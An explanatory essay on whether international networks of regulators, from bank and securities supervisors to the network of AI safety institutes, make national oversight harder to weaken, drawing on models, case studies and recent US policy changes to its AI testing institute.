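# Do networks of regulators across borders make AI oversight harder to weaken?

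## What regulator networks are and what weakening oversight means

Banks, drug makers and technology companies operate in many countries, but most of their regulators are national. Since the 1970s, regulators have dealt with this by working directly with their counterparts abroad, usually without a treaty. A standing arrangement of this kind is called a regulator network. Its members may share confidential information about firms, write common standards, or assess one another's rules (peer review). Bank supervisors formed such a network in 1974. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks, formed one of the newest in November 2024.

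A government in the AI network could order its institute to stop testing for some danger, such as a model helping a novice make a biological weapon. Membership could make that order harder to give, because colleagues abroad who run similar tests would notice the gap and ask about it. It could also make the order easier to give, because the government can tell critics that the British or the Japanese are testing for the danger anyway. Or membership may change nothing, because no other member can overrule the order.

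The United States has come fairly close to this case. In June 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a press report that the administration had told the US institute to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. By November, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (ABC News, 2026), the institute had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The institute can still test models under an order to stop publishing, but outsiders have much less information. The United States still belonged to the network in July 2026, so membership did not prevent any of this. It is harder to tell whether membership slowed or softened these changes, because nobody can observe what the same administration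 would have done with an institute that belonged to no network.

### What members of a network can do

*Transnational networks and domestic agencies* (Van der Heijden, 2020) quotes the best-known definition, by the legal scholar Anne-Marie Slaughter: "a pattern of regular and purposive relations among like government units" across borders. "Like government units" means that bank supervisors, for example, talk to bank supervisors in other countries without involving foreign ministries. In a talk summarised by the think tank Carnegie (2000), Slaughter gave an example from the Asian financial crisis of 1997 and 1998, when the US Treasury and the Federal Reserve contacted their counterparts abroad to coordinate a cut in interest rates without going through the State Department.

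It is more useful to sort networks by what their members can do than by how formal they are. Slaughter sorted them by formality in the same talk, separating standing organisations from agreements between individual agencies. But formality is a poor guide to whether a government can weaken its own regulator, because a network can have a secretariat, committees and a charter and still be unable to compel anyone. *Regulatory Networks* (2013), a handbook chapter, lists three activities: exchanging information, coordinating enforcement and harmonising rules. The first two can be grouped together, since much coordinated enforcement consists of one regulator gathering evidence for another, but decisions that bind a member need a separate category.

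Exchanging information is the most common and least demanding power. Regulators usually do it under a memorandum of understanding, a non-binding text in which they agree to share confidential material or help with investigations. Agencies like these texts because they are quick and need no treaty, but the exchange can still require a change in domestic law. *Enforcement cooperation*, guidance from New Zealand's business ministry (MBIE), warns that a regulator may lack the authority to use its information-gathering powers for a foreign regulator, or to hand over information it already holds.

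Common standards go further, because members agree on what their rules should contain. Each member must then put the standard into its own law or practice, which a parliament or ministry can refuse to do. Binding decisions are rare because they need a law that ranks above the members' own laws, and regulators outside the European Union hardly ever have one.

### The main networks

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision writes the standards for how much capital banks must hold against losses. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich countries, founded it at the end of 1974, after the failure of the German bank Herstatt disturbed currency and banking markets. The Committee says it now has 45 member institutions from 28 jurisdictions. Under its *Charter*, members make decisions by consensus, and those decisions have no legal force. Members do promise to put the standards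 into their own law on a set timetable and to undergo reviews. The standards are minimums, so members may set stricter rules. Although the standards have no legal force, countries outside the Committee have widely adopted them too, as *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the postcrisis international governance* records.

The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) does similar work for stock and derivatives markets. According to *IOSCO*, a page by the Polish financial regulator KNF, eleven agencies from North and South America met in Quito in April 1983 and opened the group to members from elsewhere. Its members now regulate more than 95% of the world's securities markets, across some 130 jurisdictions. IOSCO writes standards, but it is best known for an information-sharing agreement, the *Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding Concerning Consultation and Cooperation*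 (2002), which has 131 signatories according to Mondo Visione's *IOSCO publishes 2026 workplan*.

The agreement is not legally binding, but its terms are specific. A regulator investigating insider dealing can ask a counterpart for bank and brokerage records, the names of the people behind a company, or a statement from a witness. The counterpart cannot refuse merely because the conduct is legal in its own country. It can refuse if helping would break domestic law, if its own courts are already dealing with the same people over the same facts, or on grounds of "public interest or essential national interest", but it must give reasons. A signatory can leave on 30 days' notice, and a committee of IOSCO chairs can remove a signatory whose willingness or ability to help has demonstrably changed.

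Medicines regulators have two networks with different jobs. One is the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which began in 1990 as a joint project of regulators and drug-industry associations from Europe, Japan and the United States. It has since admitted regulators from other regions, including those of China and Brazil, and it became an association under Swiss law in 2015. It writes technical guidelines on how companies should test and manufacture drugs. Its regulatory members commit to adopting these guidelines, but the legal effect of a guideline depends on each regulator's own system. Industry associations are also members, which is unusual for such a network.

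The International Coalition of Medicines Regulatory Authorities (ICMRA), founded in 2013, is a voluntary body with no power over its members. The heads of medicines agencies use it to agree on priorities and coordinate in emergencies such as the Covid-19 pandemic.

The European Data Protection Board issues guidelines, as other networks do, but unlike them it can also settle certain disputes between national authorities with a legally binding decision. It started work in May 2018 under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Its voting members are the heads of the national data protection authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions. The authorities of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway take part without a vote.

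The network of AI safety institutes, which has dropped "safety" from its name, has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The British institute announced the network's first agreed guidance document in AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance advises outside evaluators on matters such as choosing benchmarks and making results comparable. It has no legal force, and most of the institutes are not regulators and could not impose it on a company. Members also differ in what they think the network is for. Bank supervisors on the Basel Committee undertake in its charter to promote global financial stability and "not solely national interests". NIST (2026), the US standards agency that houses the American institute, announced that the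 institute would use the AI network to "advocate for U.S. interests". Bank supervisors no doubt often promote national interests too, but they have at least signed a commitment that their colleagues can cite when they do.

### The routes by which oversight weakens

Weakening oversight means cutting its rules, enforcement, resources or independence, whether the cut comes from a government, a regulator or pressure from firms. The term does not imply that the cut is wise or unwise. Some rules cost a great deal and protect hardly anyone, so repealing them weakens oversight but may benefit citizens.

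Weakened oversight is easiest for outsiders to see when a legislature changes the rules, such as by lowering a capital requirement or removing a duty to test, because anyone can compare the old text with the new. A regulator can get much the same result without changing any rules by choosing not to act when a firm breaks one or is failing. Bank supervisors call this forbearance, and it often leaves no public trace. A finance ministry can also weaken oversight by cutting a regulator's staff or budget, or by never providing much of either. The US institute receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart gets, by ABC News's figures.

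An oversight body can lose its independence without any change in the law. The US institute's director lost the job within days of starting in April 2026, and a successor resigned after a few months. In October, Reuters relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to the president's science and cyber officials (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). Critics fear that political staff will mute unwelcome findings. Others expect the institute to gain prominence and perhaps money from being closer to the president. Both could be right, since the institute could gain resources while losing independence.

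Finally, companies can weaken oversight through regulatory arbitrage, which means moving an activity to the country, or into the legal form, where regulators control it least. The home regulator keeps the same rules, budget and independence but oversees less activity.

An AI safety institute with no rules to enforce is weakened when it loses tests, publications or access to models, rather than when rules are repealed or breaches overlooked. A decision made abroad can reduce that access. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) that the White House wanted American developers to keep new models from the British institute until US systems were secure. The government of one network member was trying to limit what another member could test. By mid-October the administration had reversed the request, according to *US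 reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a newspaper report carried by The Straits Times. The report gives no reason for the reversal, so it would be rash to count it as a success for the network.

A network may block one of these routes and leave another open. If a government cuts its banks' capital requirement below the Basel minimum, a peer review can record the deviation. But if it keeps the requirement and halves the number of inspectors, a comparison of legal texts will not show the change. IOSCO's agreement does not stop a country from repealing its own insider-dealing law. It does give some protection to a regulator's power to collect evidence, because a regulator that lost this power could lose its place in the agreement. It also reduces what a firm gains by keeping its records or money abroad. Blocking a visible route may also push a government towards a hidden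 one. Someone who studied only the written rules would then credit the network with making the regulator stricter, even though the government had weakened oversight in another way.

### What would count as evidence

A claim that a network made a regulator stricter compares what the regulator did as a member with what it would have done outside the network. Nobody can observe the latter, so researchers have to substitute the same regulator before it joined, similar regulators that stayed out, or preferably both. For example, suppose members of a network now bring an average of 30 enforcement cases a year and non-members bring 10, but before the network existed the same two groups brought 27 and 9. Members have added three cases and non-members one, so only about two cases a year could be due to the network, rather than the full gap of 20.

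The other 18 come from selection, meaning that the countries that joined were already strict. Selection is the main obstacle to learning anything from membership, and IOSCO's entry procedure nearly guarantees it. An applicant must submit its laws and a questionnaire, and a team from other members checks that it has the legal power to do what the agreement requires. So when they sign, signatories already differ from regulators that would fail the check.

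Subtracting the earlier level, as in the example, helps only if the two groups were changing at the same rate, and often they probably were not. A new government that wants to clean up its stock market may sign the agreement and hire more investigators in the same year, and those investigators would have brought the extra cases without the signature. Crises create a similar problem across whole groups of countries. The Basel Committee raised its capital standards after the 2007–2009 crash, when many governments would have tightened their rules anyway.

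Other errors make networks look weaker than they are. IOSCO keeps a list of members that lack the necessary powers but have committed to obtaining them. If a parliament passes a law so that its regulator can qualify, the network has caused the change, but in a comparison that starts on the date of signature, it will look like strictness the country already had. Outsiders may also copy the members. According to the Basel Committee, virtually every country with internationally active banks adopted the first Basel capital standard of 1988, so there were hardly any unaffected countries left to compare with. These errors bias comparisons in the opposite direction from the selection problem, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel it out.

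Regulators that joined a network reluctantly are better evidence of its effects than those that joined eagerly. Flanagan (2013) reported that IOSCO had resolved that year to suspend the voting rights and committee seats of members that had not signed its agreement. A regulator that signed under that threat had passed up earlier chances or lacked the powers to sign, so any later change in its behaviour is somewhat less likely to reflect strictness it already had. Even then, membership is a crude measure, because agencies also choose whom to work with inside a network. Van der Heijden argues that influence probably runs through these closer ties, and that research has had trouble predicting how networks affect any particular agency. The AI network, with ten members after two years, is too small and too young for such comparisons, so the evidence has to come from older networks.

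## The case that networks make national oversight stricter

Members of a regulator network mostly have to persuade one another, but at home each of them can write rules, fine companies or withhold licences. Slaughter, in *A New World Order*, argued that networks are effective because officials make voluntary agreements with one another and then carry them out with the legal force of their own state. Treaties are slower because, after diplomats agree, they have to get legislatures and agencies at home to act.

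Slaughter expected national rules to converge, governments to comply better with their international obligations, and agencies to cooperate more on each other's cases. But these changes don't necessarily make oversight stricter, because regulators can converge on a lax rule and cooperate in applying it. Optimists therefore need a further reason to expect regulators to converge on the stricter rule.

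In a study of securities, antitrust and environmental regulators that Slaughter draws on heavily, the legal scholar Kal Raustiala found that rules and practices spread from stronger regulators to weaker ones. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) trained hundreds of foreign officials a year and used its agreements with foreign regulators to spread American rules on insider dealing, disclosure and fraud. If a foreign regulator lacked the power to enforce such rules, the SEC generally asked it to obtain legislation. For a country that had never punished insider dealing, adopting the American rules meant stricter oversight.

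Weaker regulators had their own reason to join, since each new member that will answer requests for evidence makes the network more useful to the others. Raustiala expected rules to converge most where one regulator dominates, as the SEC did in securities. In antitrust, the European Union was a serious rival to the United States, and Eastern Europe followed the EU instead. If Raustiala is right, the strictness of the rules that spread depends on which regulator exports them, and a dominant regulator that relaxed its own rules could teach the relaxed version in the same courses. Slaughter conceded that nobody had good evidence on how far rules had converged, let alone on whether networks were the cause.

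### Agencies that gain independence from their ministries

In *Escaping the International Governance Dilemma*, Eberlein and Newman (2008) make a more specific argument about who controls a regulator. European governments have delegated power both down to specialised national agencies and up to the EU. A network of these agencies has a formal role in EU policymaking, and its members already hold powers under national law. Data protection, one of the two fields they examined, is the optimists' best case. In another 2008 study, Newman found that national privacy agencies had pooled their expertise and resources through a network, and were then able to defy both their own ministries and the European Commission, which were hesitant to regulate the storage and use of personal data.

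Bach, Ruffing and Yesilkagit (2014), in *The Differential Empowering Effects of Europeanization on the Autonomy of National Agencies*, looked for the same effect across whole governments. Bach and Ruffing had already found in 2013 that German agencies involved in EU policymaking had more autonomy from their ministries. Their explanation is that an agency in a European network learns what foreign experts think and which compromises the other members would have accepted, while its ministry, which did not take part, has to rely on the agency's account.

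The 2014 study used surveys of the heads of German and Dutch agencies. It scored each agency's involvement in EU work from 5 to 25 and compared the score with how much autonomy the agency's head reported. An agency with ten more points of involvement scored higher on a five-point scale of autonomy in developing policy, by about 0.65 points in Germany and about 0.43 in the Netherlands. Involvement made no detectable difference to autonomy in carrying policy out, such as choosing which industries to inspect.

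These effects are modest, and the direction of cause is uncertain, because a ministry may send to Brussels the agencies it already leaves alone. Ruffing acknowledged in *How European Coordination Empowers National Agencies* that such surveys had not settled how the effect comes about. A more serious problem for the argument is that the surveys found no effect on how agencies carry out policy, which is when forbearance happens. At most, these agencies gained protection when drafting rules. An autonomous agency can also use its freedom to be lenient, so the argument works only for agencies that want to be stricter than their ministers do.

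### Merger review across the Atlantic

A network can also help a regulator against the firms it oversees. Large companies that merge often need approval in both Brussels and Washington. Damro (2011), in *Regulators, Firms and Information*, studied how the competition authorities on the two sides came to work together, chiefly through the EU-US Mergers Working Group they set up in October 1999.

Merging firms know far more about their markets than the officials who review the merger. When two authorities work separately, firms can give each a different selection of facts. They can also notify the friendlier authority first and then use its approval as an argument with the other. EU and American authorities could not freely compare files, because EU law forbade sharing a firm's confidential information without its consent. American law was more permissive, but with an expectation of reciprocity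 that the Europeans could not meet.

The working group got round this without new law. In October 2002 the authorities published guidelines that asked firms to discuss timing with both sides before filing with either. The guidelines also encouraged joint interviews with executives, brought in third parties whose evidence could be compared with the firms' own, and offered sample letters by which a firm could waive confidentiality. The authorities also wanted to keep politicians out. Opposite decisions on the same merger tend to bring in ministers and members of Congress, and may end in a trade dispute. The guidelines made such decisions less likely.

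Damro concluded that the regulators had captured the firms, the reverse of the usual worry that an industry will capture its regulator. That is probably too strong, because firms wanted quick approval and protection for their secrets, the guidelines helped with both, and waivers remained voluntary. Damro's sources are mainly agreements, official reports, speeches and interviews, which are good evidence of who shaped the procedure but not of whether the authorities blocked more harmful mergers. Still, the case shows that regulators gained influence relative to both firms and politicians, using only the discretion they already had.

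### Five mechanisms and their weak points

The optimists' arguments rest on at least five separate mechanisms, and a network may have some of them without the others.

Networks can make national oversight stricter by giving supervisors better information. A bank supervisor can inspect the local subsidiary but may know little about the parent's loans elsewhere, which a colleague abroad can provide. This information makes oversight stricter only if the supervisor wants to act on it. Carletti, Dell'Ariccia and Marquez (2016), in *Supervisory Incentives in a Banking Union*, modelled a case in which it may not. Local supervisors inspect the banks, but a tougher central supervisor decides whether to intervene. A local supervisor that would rather spare a bank can prevent intervention by inspecting it less thoroughly. The central supervisor may then know less than independent local supervisors would,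 and banks take more risk. This happens only when the two supervisors disagree strongly enough; otherwise the tougher supervisor makes banks more careful. Few networks have a central supervisor, but any regulator that expects foreign colleagues to request its file on a case has some reason not to open that file.

Information may also fail to reach the regulator who needs it most. The economist Thorsten Beck (2025) gives the example of UniCredit, an Italian bank. In 2017 it had 24% of the market in Bosnia-Herzegovina, but its subsidiary there made up only 0.4% of the group's balance sheet. The Bosnian supervisors therefore had far more at stake in the subsidiary than the bank's home supervisor did.

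Officials who meet regularly may also care what their colleagues think of them. Slaughter compared networks to close-knit trades, such as diamond merchants, who keep order among themselves without going to court. At the time, the Basel Committee met four times a year and could hold members to their agreements only through mutual monitoring and peer pressure. Peers can also embolden officials. Slaughter cites Richard Goldstone, a South African judge, who recalled that judges under apartheid were more willing to assert their independence when American observers sat in court.

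This argument assumes that members of a network will make a lax colleague uncomfortable, and Slaughter herself doubted that they often would. Officials from different countries dislike censuring one another, partly because they may be censured next. She had more faith in making admission conditional on good conduct, but she was mostly describing what networks could become. IOSCO does set conditions for admission, though they concern applicants' legal powers more than their willingness to use them. Members also earn esteem by acting on whatever the group believes, so a committee convinced that banks are overregulated would admire the member who cut the most rules.

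A regulator under pressure at home can also point to an international commitment. Slaughter described codes of best practice as a "safe harbor" for officials who must defend a choice to their superiors. Critics of networks object to the same effect. *Reforming the Financial Regulators*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, complains that US regulators "face substantial pressure to follow the international consensus". But the commitment protects a regulator only if the government minds being seen to break it. Slaughter thought it legitimate for a government to study the common standard, decide that its own country is different, and openly depart from the standard. She called this informed divergence, and a minister who wants to weaken a rule can claim to be doing the same.

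Pooled expertise matters most to regulators with few staff and little experience. The US Environmental Protection Agency offered more than 20 courses to foreign officials, and American antitrust officials spent months or years working in countries from Poland to New Zealand. Raustiala argued that this builds capacity, so that weak states can comply with obligations they had accepted but could not meet. Training helps when regulators are lenient because they lack skill, but often they lack permission or money, or don't want to upset a large employer. Where skill is the obstacle, as in a country setting up its first securities regulator, this may be the most dependable of the five mechanisms, because nobody has to act against their own interests.

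Finally, a network may lead regulators to consider the harm their leniency does abroad. Beck and two colleagues found signs in 2013 that bank supervisors acting alone do not. They estimated how long supervisors had waited to step in from the cost of insuring against the bank's default at that moment, reasoning that a higher cost meant a longer wait. Supervisors waited longer when more of the bank's depositors and borrowers were foreign, and stepped in sooner when more of its shareholders were. Shareholders gain if a weak bank keeps operating, while depositors and borrowers bear much of the cost if it fails.

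Ignoring foreigners' interests does not always make a regulator lax. Haufler and Maier (2017), in *Regulatory competition in capital standards with selection effects among banks*, noted that several countries had set capital standards above the agreed Basel III level, which is hard to reconcile with a race to the bottom. In their model, a country that raises its standard harms its neighbours by shifting risk to foreign taxpayers and reducing the total supply of credit. Countries that took this harm into account would choose lower standards than they do when acting alone.

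### Why regulators acting alone may set standards too low

The best-known argument for the opposite view comes from *Competition among regulators and credit market integration* (Dell'Ariccia and Marquez, 2006). *Governance and Policy Challenges of Forming and Running a Supervisory and Regulatory Union* (Dell'Ariccia, 2015) sets out the reasoning. Banks compete across borders, but each has a national regulator who cares about both the stability of the country's banking system and the profits of its banks. Stricter rules improve stability but reduce profits, so the regulator tries to balance the two.

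Two effects then push each regulator towards weaker rules. Safer banks at home also make foreign banks safer, because they lend to and trade with one another, but the home regulator gets no credit for this. Stricter rules also drive business to foreign competitors, and the regulator counts its own banks' loss but not the foreign banks' gain. Each regulator therefore stops tightening too early, and neither wants to tighten alone. A single regulator for both countries would count the effects in both and set stricter rules.

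The drawback is that a single regulator may have to apply the same standard everywhere, even where countries need different ones. Dell'Ariccia and Marquez concluded that similar countries are more likely to form such a union. Beck and Wagner (2014), in *Supranational Supervision*, used a different model and reached a similar conclusion, that joint supervision is more likely to be worthwhile when bank failures do a lot of damage across borders and the countries are alike. In data on 93 countries from 1995 to 2013, Beck and colleagues found that pairs of countries were more likely to have a supervisory agreement if their banking systems were closely linked, and less likely if the countries differed. This gives the theory some support, but it also means that the countries with agreements are not a random sample.

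Dell'Ariccia and Marquez also found two results that are less encouraging for networks. A few countries may hesitate to form a union if their banks also compete with banks outside it. Once a union exists, outsiders have less reason to join because they already benefit from the stability that the members' stricter rules create.

### A worked example with two countries

The following example is an invented illustration, much simpler than the model of Dell'Ariccia and Marquez. Two countries each choose a level of strictness, s. Country i gains a_i for each unit of its own strictness and b for each unit of its neighbour's, and it pays a cost of s_i²/2. Its net gain is therefore

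a_i × s_i + b × s_j − s_i²/2

where s_j is the neighbour's strictness. The cost is such that each further unit is dearer than the one before: at level 6, a little more strictness costs 6 per unit. A country acting alone tightens until that cost equals a_i, and ignores b, because b measures what it does for its neighbour. If the two countries maximise their combined gain, each tightens until the cost equals a_i + b.

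Let b be 4. If a is 6 in both countries, each country acting alone chooses 6 and has a net gain of 42. Acting together, they both choose 10 and have a net gain of 50 each. In the other rows of the table, a stays at 6 in one country and is lower in the other, less willing country.

| Value of a in the two countries | Levels chosen alone | Best common level | Less willing country's net gain alone | Its highest net gain under any common level |
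|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | 6 and 6 | 10 | 42 (either country) | 50, at level 10 |
| 6 and 4 | 6 and 4 | 9 | 32 | 32, at level 8 |
| 6 and 2 | 6 and 2 | 8 | 26 | 18, at level 6 |

In the second row, the common level that maximises the combined gain is 9, but the laxer country would get only 31.5 there, against 32 alone. The only common level that leaves it no worse off is 8. A common level of 5, halfway between the 4 and 6 the countries choose alone, would give the laxer country just 27.5, because it would have tightened its rules while its neighbour relaxed. It will agree only if the stricter country also tightens its rules beyond the level it would choose alone. In Dell'Ariccia and Marquez's model, too, all the countries prefer a common standard only if it is higher than the one the strictest would choose alone.

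In the third row, no common level is acceptable to both countries. The less willing country gets 26 by staying at 2 and benefiting from its neighbour's 6, but at most 18 from any shared standard. The stricter country could pay it to accept a common level of 8, since the stricter country would gain more than the other would lose, but regulators can rarely pay one another. The countries could also agree on different levels. With levels of 10 and 6, each would get 34, compared with 26 without an agreement.

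The result also depends on the sign of b, which is negative if strictness harms the neighbour, as Haufler and Maier suppose. With b at −2 and a at 6 in both countries, each would choose a strictness of 6 when acting alone and 4 when cooperating, so cooperation would make oversight laxer.

A country can gain by breaking even a good agreement. In the first row, a country that promised 10 and quietly went back to 6 while its neighbour kept its word would get 58 instead of 50. Peer pressure, or the risk of losing access to other members' evidence, would have to outweigh that gain of 8. Verdier's *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* expresses doubt that networks can do this when national interests conflict. If they can, cooperation may raise standards well above what regulators would choose alone. But in a network that decides by consensus, sets one standard for everyone and cannot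 compensate the losers, the least willing member limits how far standards rise.

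## The case that networks spread weak standards or change little

Critics of networks make two claims. One is that networks make regulators more lenient than they would have been alone. The other is that networks have little influence, so members mostly do what they would have done anyway. These claims are hard to reconcile, because a network too weak to hold its members to strict rules should also be too weak to hold them to lax ones.

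### How a uniform capital rule can spread leniency

Countries can agree on how much capital banks must hold without agreeing on what to do with a bank that fails. One supervisor may close the bank and wipe out its shareholders, while another keeps it open by using public money or by waiting. Acharya (2003), in *Is the International Convergence of Capital Adequacy Regulation Desirable?*, modelled this partial convergence and found that it can make supervisors more lenient.

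In an invented example, a bank holds 8 of its shareholders' money. It can make safe loans, which earn the shareholders 2, or risky loans, which earn 8 half the time and lose 12 the other half. The risky loans lose 2 on average, so society would be better off without them. If the supervisor closes failed banks, the shareholders lose their 8 when the risky loans go bad. They then gain nothing on average from the gamble, so they prefer the safe loans. If a more forgiving supervisor keeps the failed bank open and leaves the shareholders a stake worth 6, they lose only 2 in a bad year and still gain 8 in a good one. The risky loans now earn them 3 on average, so they gamble.

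The forgiving country could prevent this by requiring more capital. If shareholders had to put in 11 and still kept 6 after a failure, a bad year would cost them 5. The gamble would then bring 1.5 on average, less than the safe loans. In Acharya's model, the trouble starts because every country applies the same capital requirement, however forgiving it is.

Leniency then spreads across the border. Banks that expect to earn 3 can pay depositors more, or charge borrowers less, than banks that expect to earn 2, and still come out ahead. The stricter country's banks lose business even though their supervisor has changed nothing. If that supervisor cares about the owners of domestic banks, it now has a reason to become more lenient too. Acharya called the possible result "a regression toward the worst closure policy", which would occur without any change to the written capital standard.

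Supervisors can also be lenient long before a bank fails. Banks calculate their regulatory capital by subtracting various items from the equity in their accounts, and countries apply these deductions differently. A supervisor can therefore let a bank look safer than it is without changing the required ratio.

Acharya's argument depends on banks competing across borders and supervisors favouring bank owners, and both are common enough. It also depends on lenient countries requiring no more capital than the agreed level. They may require more than the Basel minimum, though supervisors who are close to bank owners are the least likely to do so. The uniform rule does worse than an arrangement in which capital and closure policies match, but a bigger problem for the argument is that regulators acting alone might not produce that arrangement either. Without any agreement, a lenient country might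 well have combined forbearance with low capital requirements, and its banks would have undercut their neighbours by more. The model is therefore at least as good a reason to extend cooperation to the handling of failing banks as to give up common capital rules.

### How banks influence the shared standard

Acharya takes the capital standard as given, but it may be weak from the start if the banks help to write it. *From failure to failure* (Lall, 2012) traces how this happened with Basel II, which the Basel Committee completed in 2004. The Committee set out to keep at least as much capital in the banking system as before, but it ended up letting the largest banks estimate their credit risk with their own models, which by official estimates would have cut their capital requirements.

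Lall explains this by the large banks' early access to the Committee. Their lobby, the Institute of International Finance (IIF), had close personal ties to the Committee. A former chairman of the Committee had helped found the IIF, and the chairman during most of the work on Basel II was an old friend of the IIF's managing director. The IIF was already arguing for the use of the banks' own models in November 1997, and it set up a group to advise the Committee before negotiations began.

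Regulators were sceptical at first. In 1998 economists at the Bank of England warned of "significant hurdles", and two at the Federal Reserve found that large American banks' rating systems were less advanced than regulators had assumed. The Committee's first consultation paper gave the idea only a few paragraphs, but by mid-2000 every member had accepted it. Small banks and developing countries learned how far the plan had advanced when the second draft came out in 2001, and by then the large banks had spent heavily on new systems. An official of an American association of community banks recalled that the approach was "already set in stone". When five developing countries complained in 2002, the chairman accused them of trying to "derail the whole process".

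The industry won other concessions too. The Committee dropped a proposed charge for the risks of credit derivatives after the derivatives industry objected. For banks using their own models, it also cut the capital needed against the top-rated slices of securitised loans by almost two-thirds from its first draft. One former member of the Committee admitted that "in good times, it's hard to go against the banks."

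Lall thinks that officials' independence from their ministries, which optimists count as a gain, let banks influence the rules. If a well-informed legislature has to approve an agreement, groups that get involved late can still have it rejected, so getting involved early brings little advantage. But capital rules are too technical for most legislators, and the Committee met in private. Lall finds some support for this in Basel III, the standard that followed the 2007–2009 crash. The proposals were tough while the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, were driving the reform. After the detailed drafting returned to the Committee in 2010, its members relaxed or postponed several of them. However, public anger was fading at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much the change of venue mattered. Lall calls Basel III a failure by the Committee's own aims, although it raised the minimum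 for the best-quality capital from 2% to 4.5% of risk-weighted assets.

Lall mostly explains provisions on which the large banks won, but judging the strength of their lobby also requires knowing about the campaigns it lost. Young (2012), in *Transnational regulatory capture?*, used archives and interviews with participants in the Basel II negotiations. He found that lobbyists had unprecedented access, but that access did not always bring influence, and influence sometimes made the rules stricter. Young's doctoral thesis, *Private sector influence and the international political economy of banking regulation* (2010), followed lobbying campaigns at the international level and in five countries. Their success depended heavily on whether businesses were fighting one another. No single condition was enough for success, and the combination that was enough was fragile.

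The two accounts can be reconciled. The large banks faced little opposition while the Committee was deciding on the banks' own models, because the businesses that stood to lose objected too late. Banks probably capture a network most easily when their rivals do not yet know what its regulators are discussing.

Banks can also influence the Committee through their own national regulators. Haselmann, Sarkar and colleagues (2022), in *The Political Economy of Financial Regulation*, studied leaked positions that regulators from the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, France and Japan took on Basel II and III. A regulator was 30% more likely to oppose a proposal if its country's largest banks opposed it. The effect was stronger when the proposal would hurt those banks more than their foreign rivals. Smaller banks' views made no difference, even where those banks together had more of the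 market. This makes it harder to believe that the regulators were simply protecting the national economy. Regulators who had worked at large banks were the most likely to side with them.

Supervisors' positions could change quickly. Output floors limit how far a bank can reduce its capital requirement by using its own models. In October 2015 a senior German supervisor called them "a reasonable approach", but about a year later the same supervisor wanted no floor.

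The Committee needs unanimity, so one regulator's opposition can be enough to weaken a proposal. Haselmann and colleagues found some dilution in 11 of 30 proposals. Dilution was more likely when a proposal hit some countries' large banks harder than others'. American and British regulators tended to resist rules that hurt investment banks, while European regulators blocked most increases in capital requirements. This is good evidence that members defend their own banks, but weaker evidence that the network weakens oversight. The other 19 proposals were not diluted, and a diluted proposal can still be stricter than the law it replaces, because the study compares final rules with the Committee's first drafts, not with what each country would have done alone.

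A common standard can do harm even if nobody has lobbied for it. Haselmann and colleagues cite the legal scholar Roberta Romano, who argues that the Basel accords can amplify regulators' errors. If every country follows the same mistaken rule, banks everywhere may adopt similar strategies and get into trouble together. When countries have different rules, one regulator's mistake does less damage, and the others have a chance to notice it.

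### What supervisors tell one another when their interests differ

The separate claim that networks change little applies even to exchanging information. In *Cooperation in international banking supervision*, Holthausen and Rønde modelled two supervisors of a multinational bank who each care only about their own country. The supervisors communicate through what game theorists call cheap talk, messages that are free to send and that the receiver cannot verify.

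In games of this kind, the sender can usually convey only coarse information. Suppose the host supervisor knows the bank's health on a scale from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely, and the home supervisor decides whether to close the bank. The home supervisor would want to close it at any score below 50, but the host supervisor, whose country would lose a large lender, would want to close it only below 30. If the home supervisor believed exact scores, the host supervisor would benefit from reporting a 40 as a 60. The home supervisor knows this, so it cannot rely on the reported score.

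A cruder message can still work. Suppose the host supervisor doesn't share a bank's score, but says "keep it open" if the score is above 30 and "close it" otherwise. The banks it says to keep open have an average score of 65, so the home supervisor does best to follow the advice. But some of those banks score between 30 and 50, and the home supervisor would have closed them if it had known their scores.

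Holthausen and Rønde found that supervisors cannot reach the best decisions about closing banks unless their countries' interests match perfectly, and that decisions improve as those interests come closer. In a later version of the paper, they showed that supervisors close some banks that should survive and spare some that should not. A bank can also escape closure by choosing where to place its investments. A supranational supervisor has no information of its own, but giving it the decision can improve the outcome, presumably because it would count the losses in both countries.

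The model is less suited to information that the recipient can verify. A securities regulator that requests bank records under IOSCO's agreement receives documents it can check, while a supervisor's opinion on whether a struggling bank's loans will recover is much closer to cheap talk. Networks may therefore be more useful for proving that a trader broke the law than for deciding whether to close a bank. The model also covers only a single exchange of messages, but supervisors who expect to need one another's help next year have some reason to be candid.

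### Conflicts that networks cannot settle

In *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits*, written largely in answer to Slaughter, the legal scholar Pierre-Hugues Verdier makes a broader case that networks have little effect. He asked whether networks worked, while other critics had asked whether they were accountable or legitimate. Verdier argues that national regulators answer to legislatures, courts and interest groups at home, so they bargain for domestic interests much as diplomats do.

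Networks coordinate well where no member gains by breaking the arrangement, as with the timing of merger reviews. Agreement is harder when every member wants a common rule but each prefers its own version, since some members' banks will have to pay for the change. Diplomats might settle such a conflict by trading a concession on banking for one on farm exports, but bank supervisors can't make that trade. Verdier expects them to weaken the standard or adopt the one that powerful states favour. Even after members agree, networks have few ways to detect or punish those that break the agreement.

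Verdier tested the argument on networks in banking, securities and competition law. Competition authorities had reduced inconsistencies and delays in merger reviews. Securities regulators in developed markets had cooperated well against fraud, but had less success with offshore financial centres, because many of these attract business with looser and less transparent rules. Powerful countries resorted to coercing these centres through bodies such as the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. Verdier (2013) later pointed out that regulators had written detailed rules on bank capital but had long made negligible progress on insurance, hedge funds and credit rating agencies.

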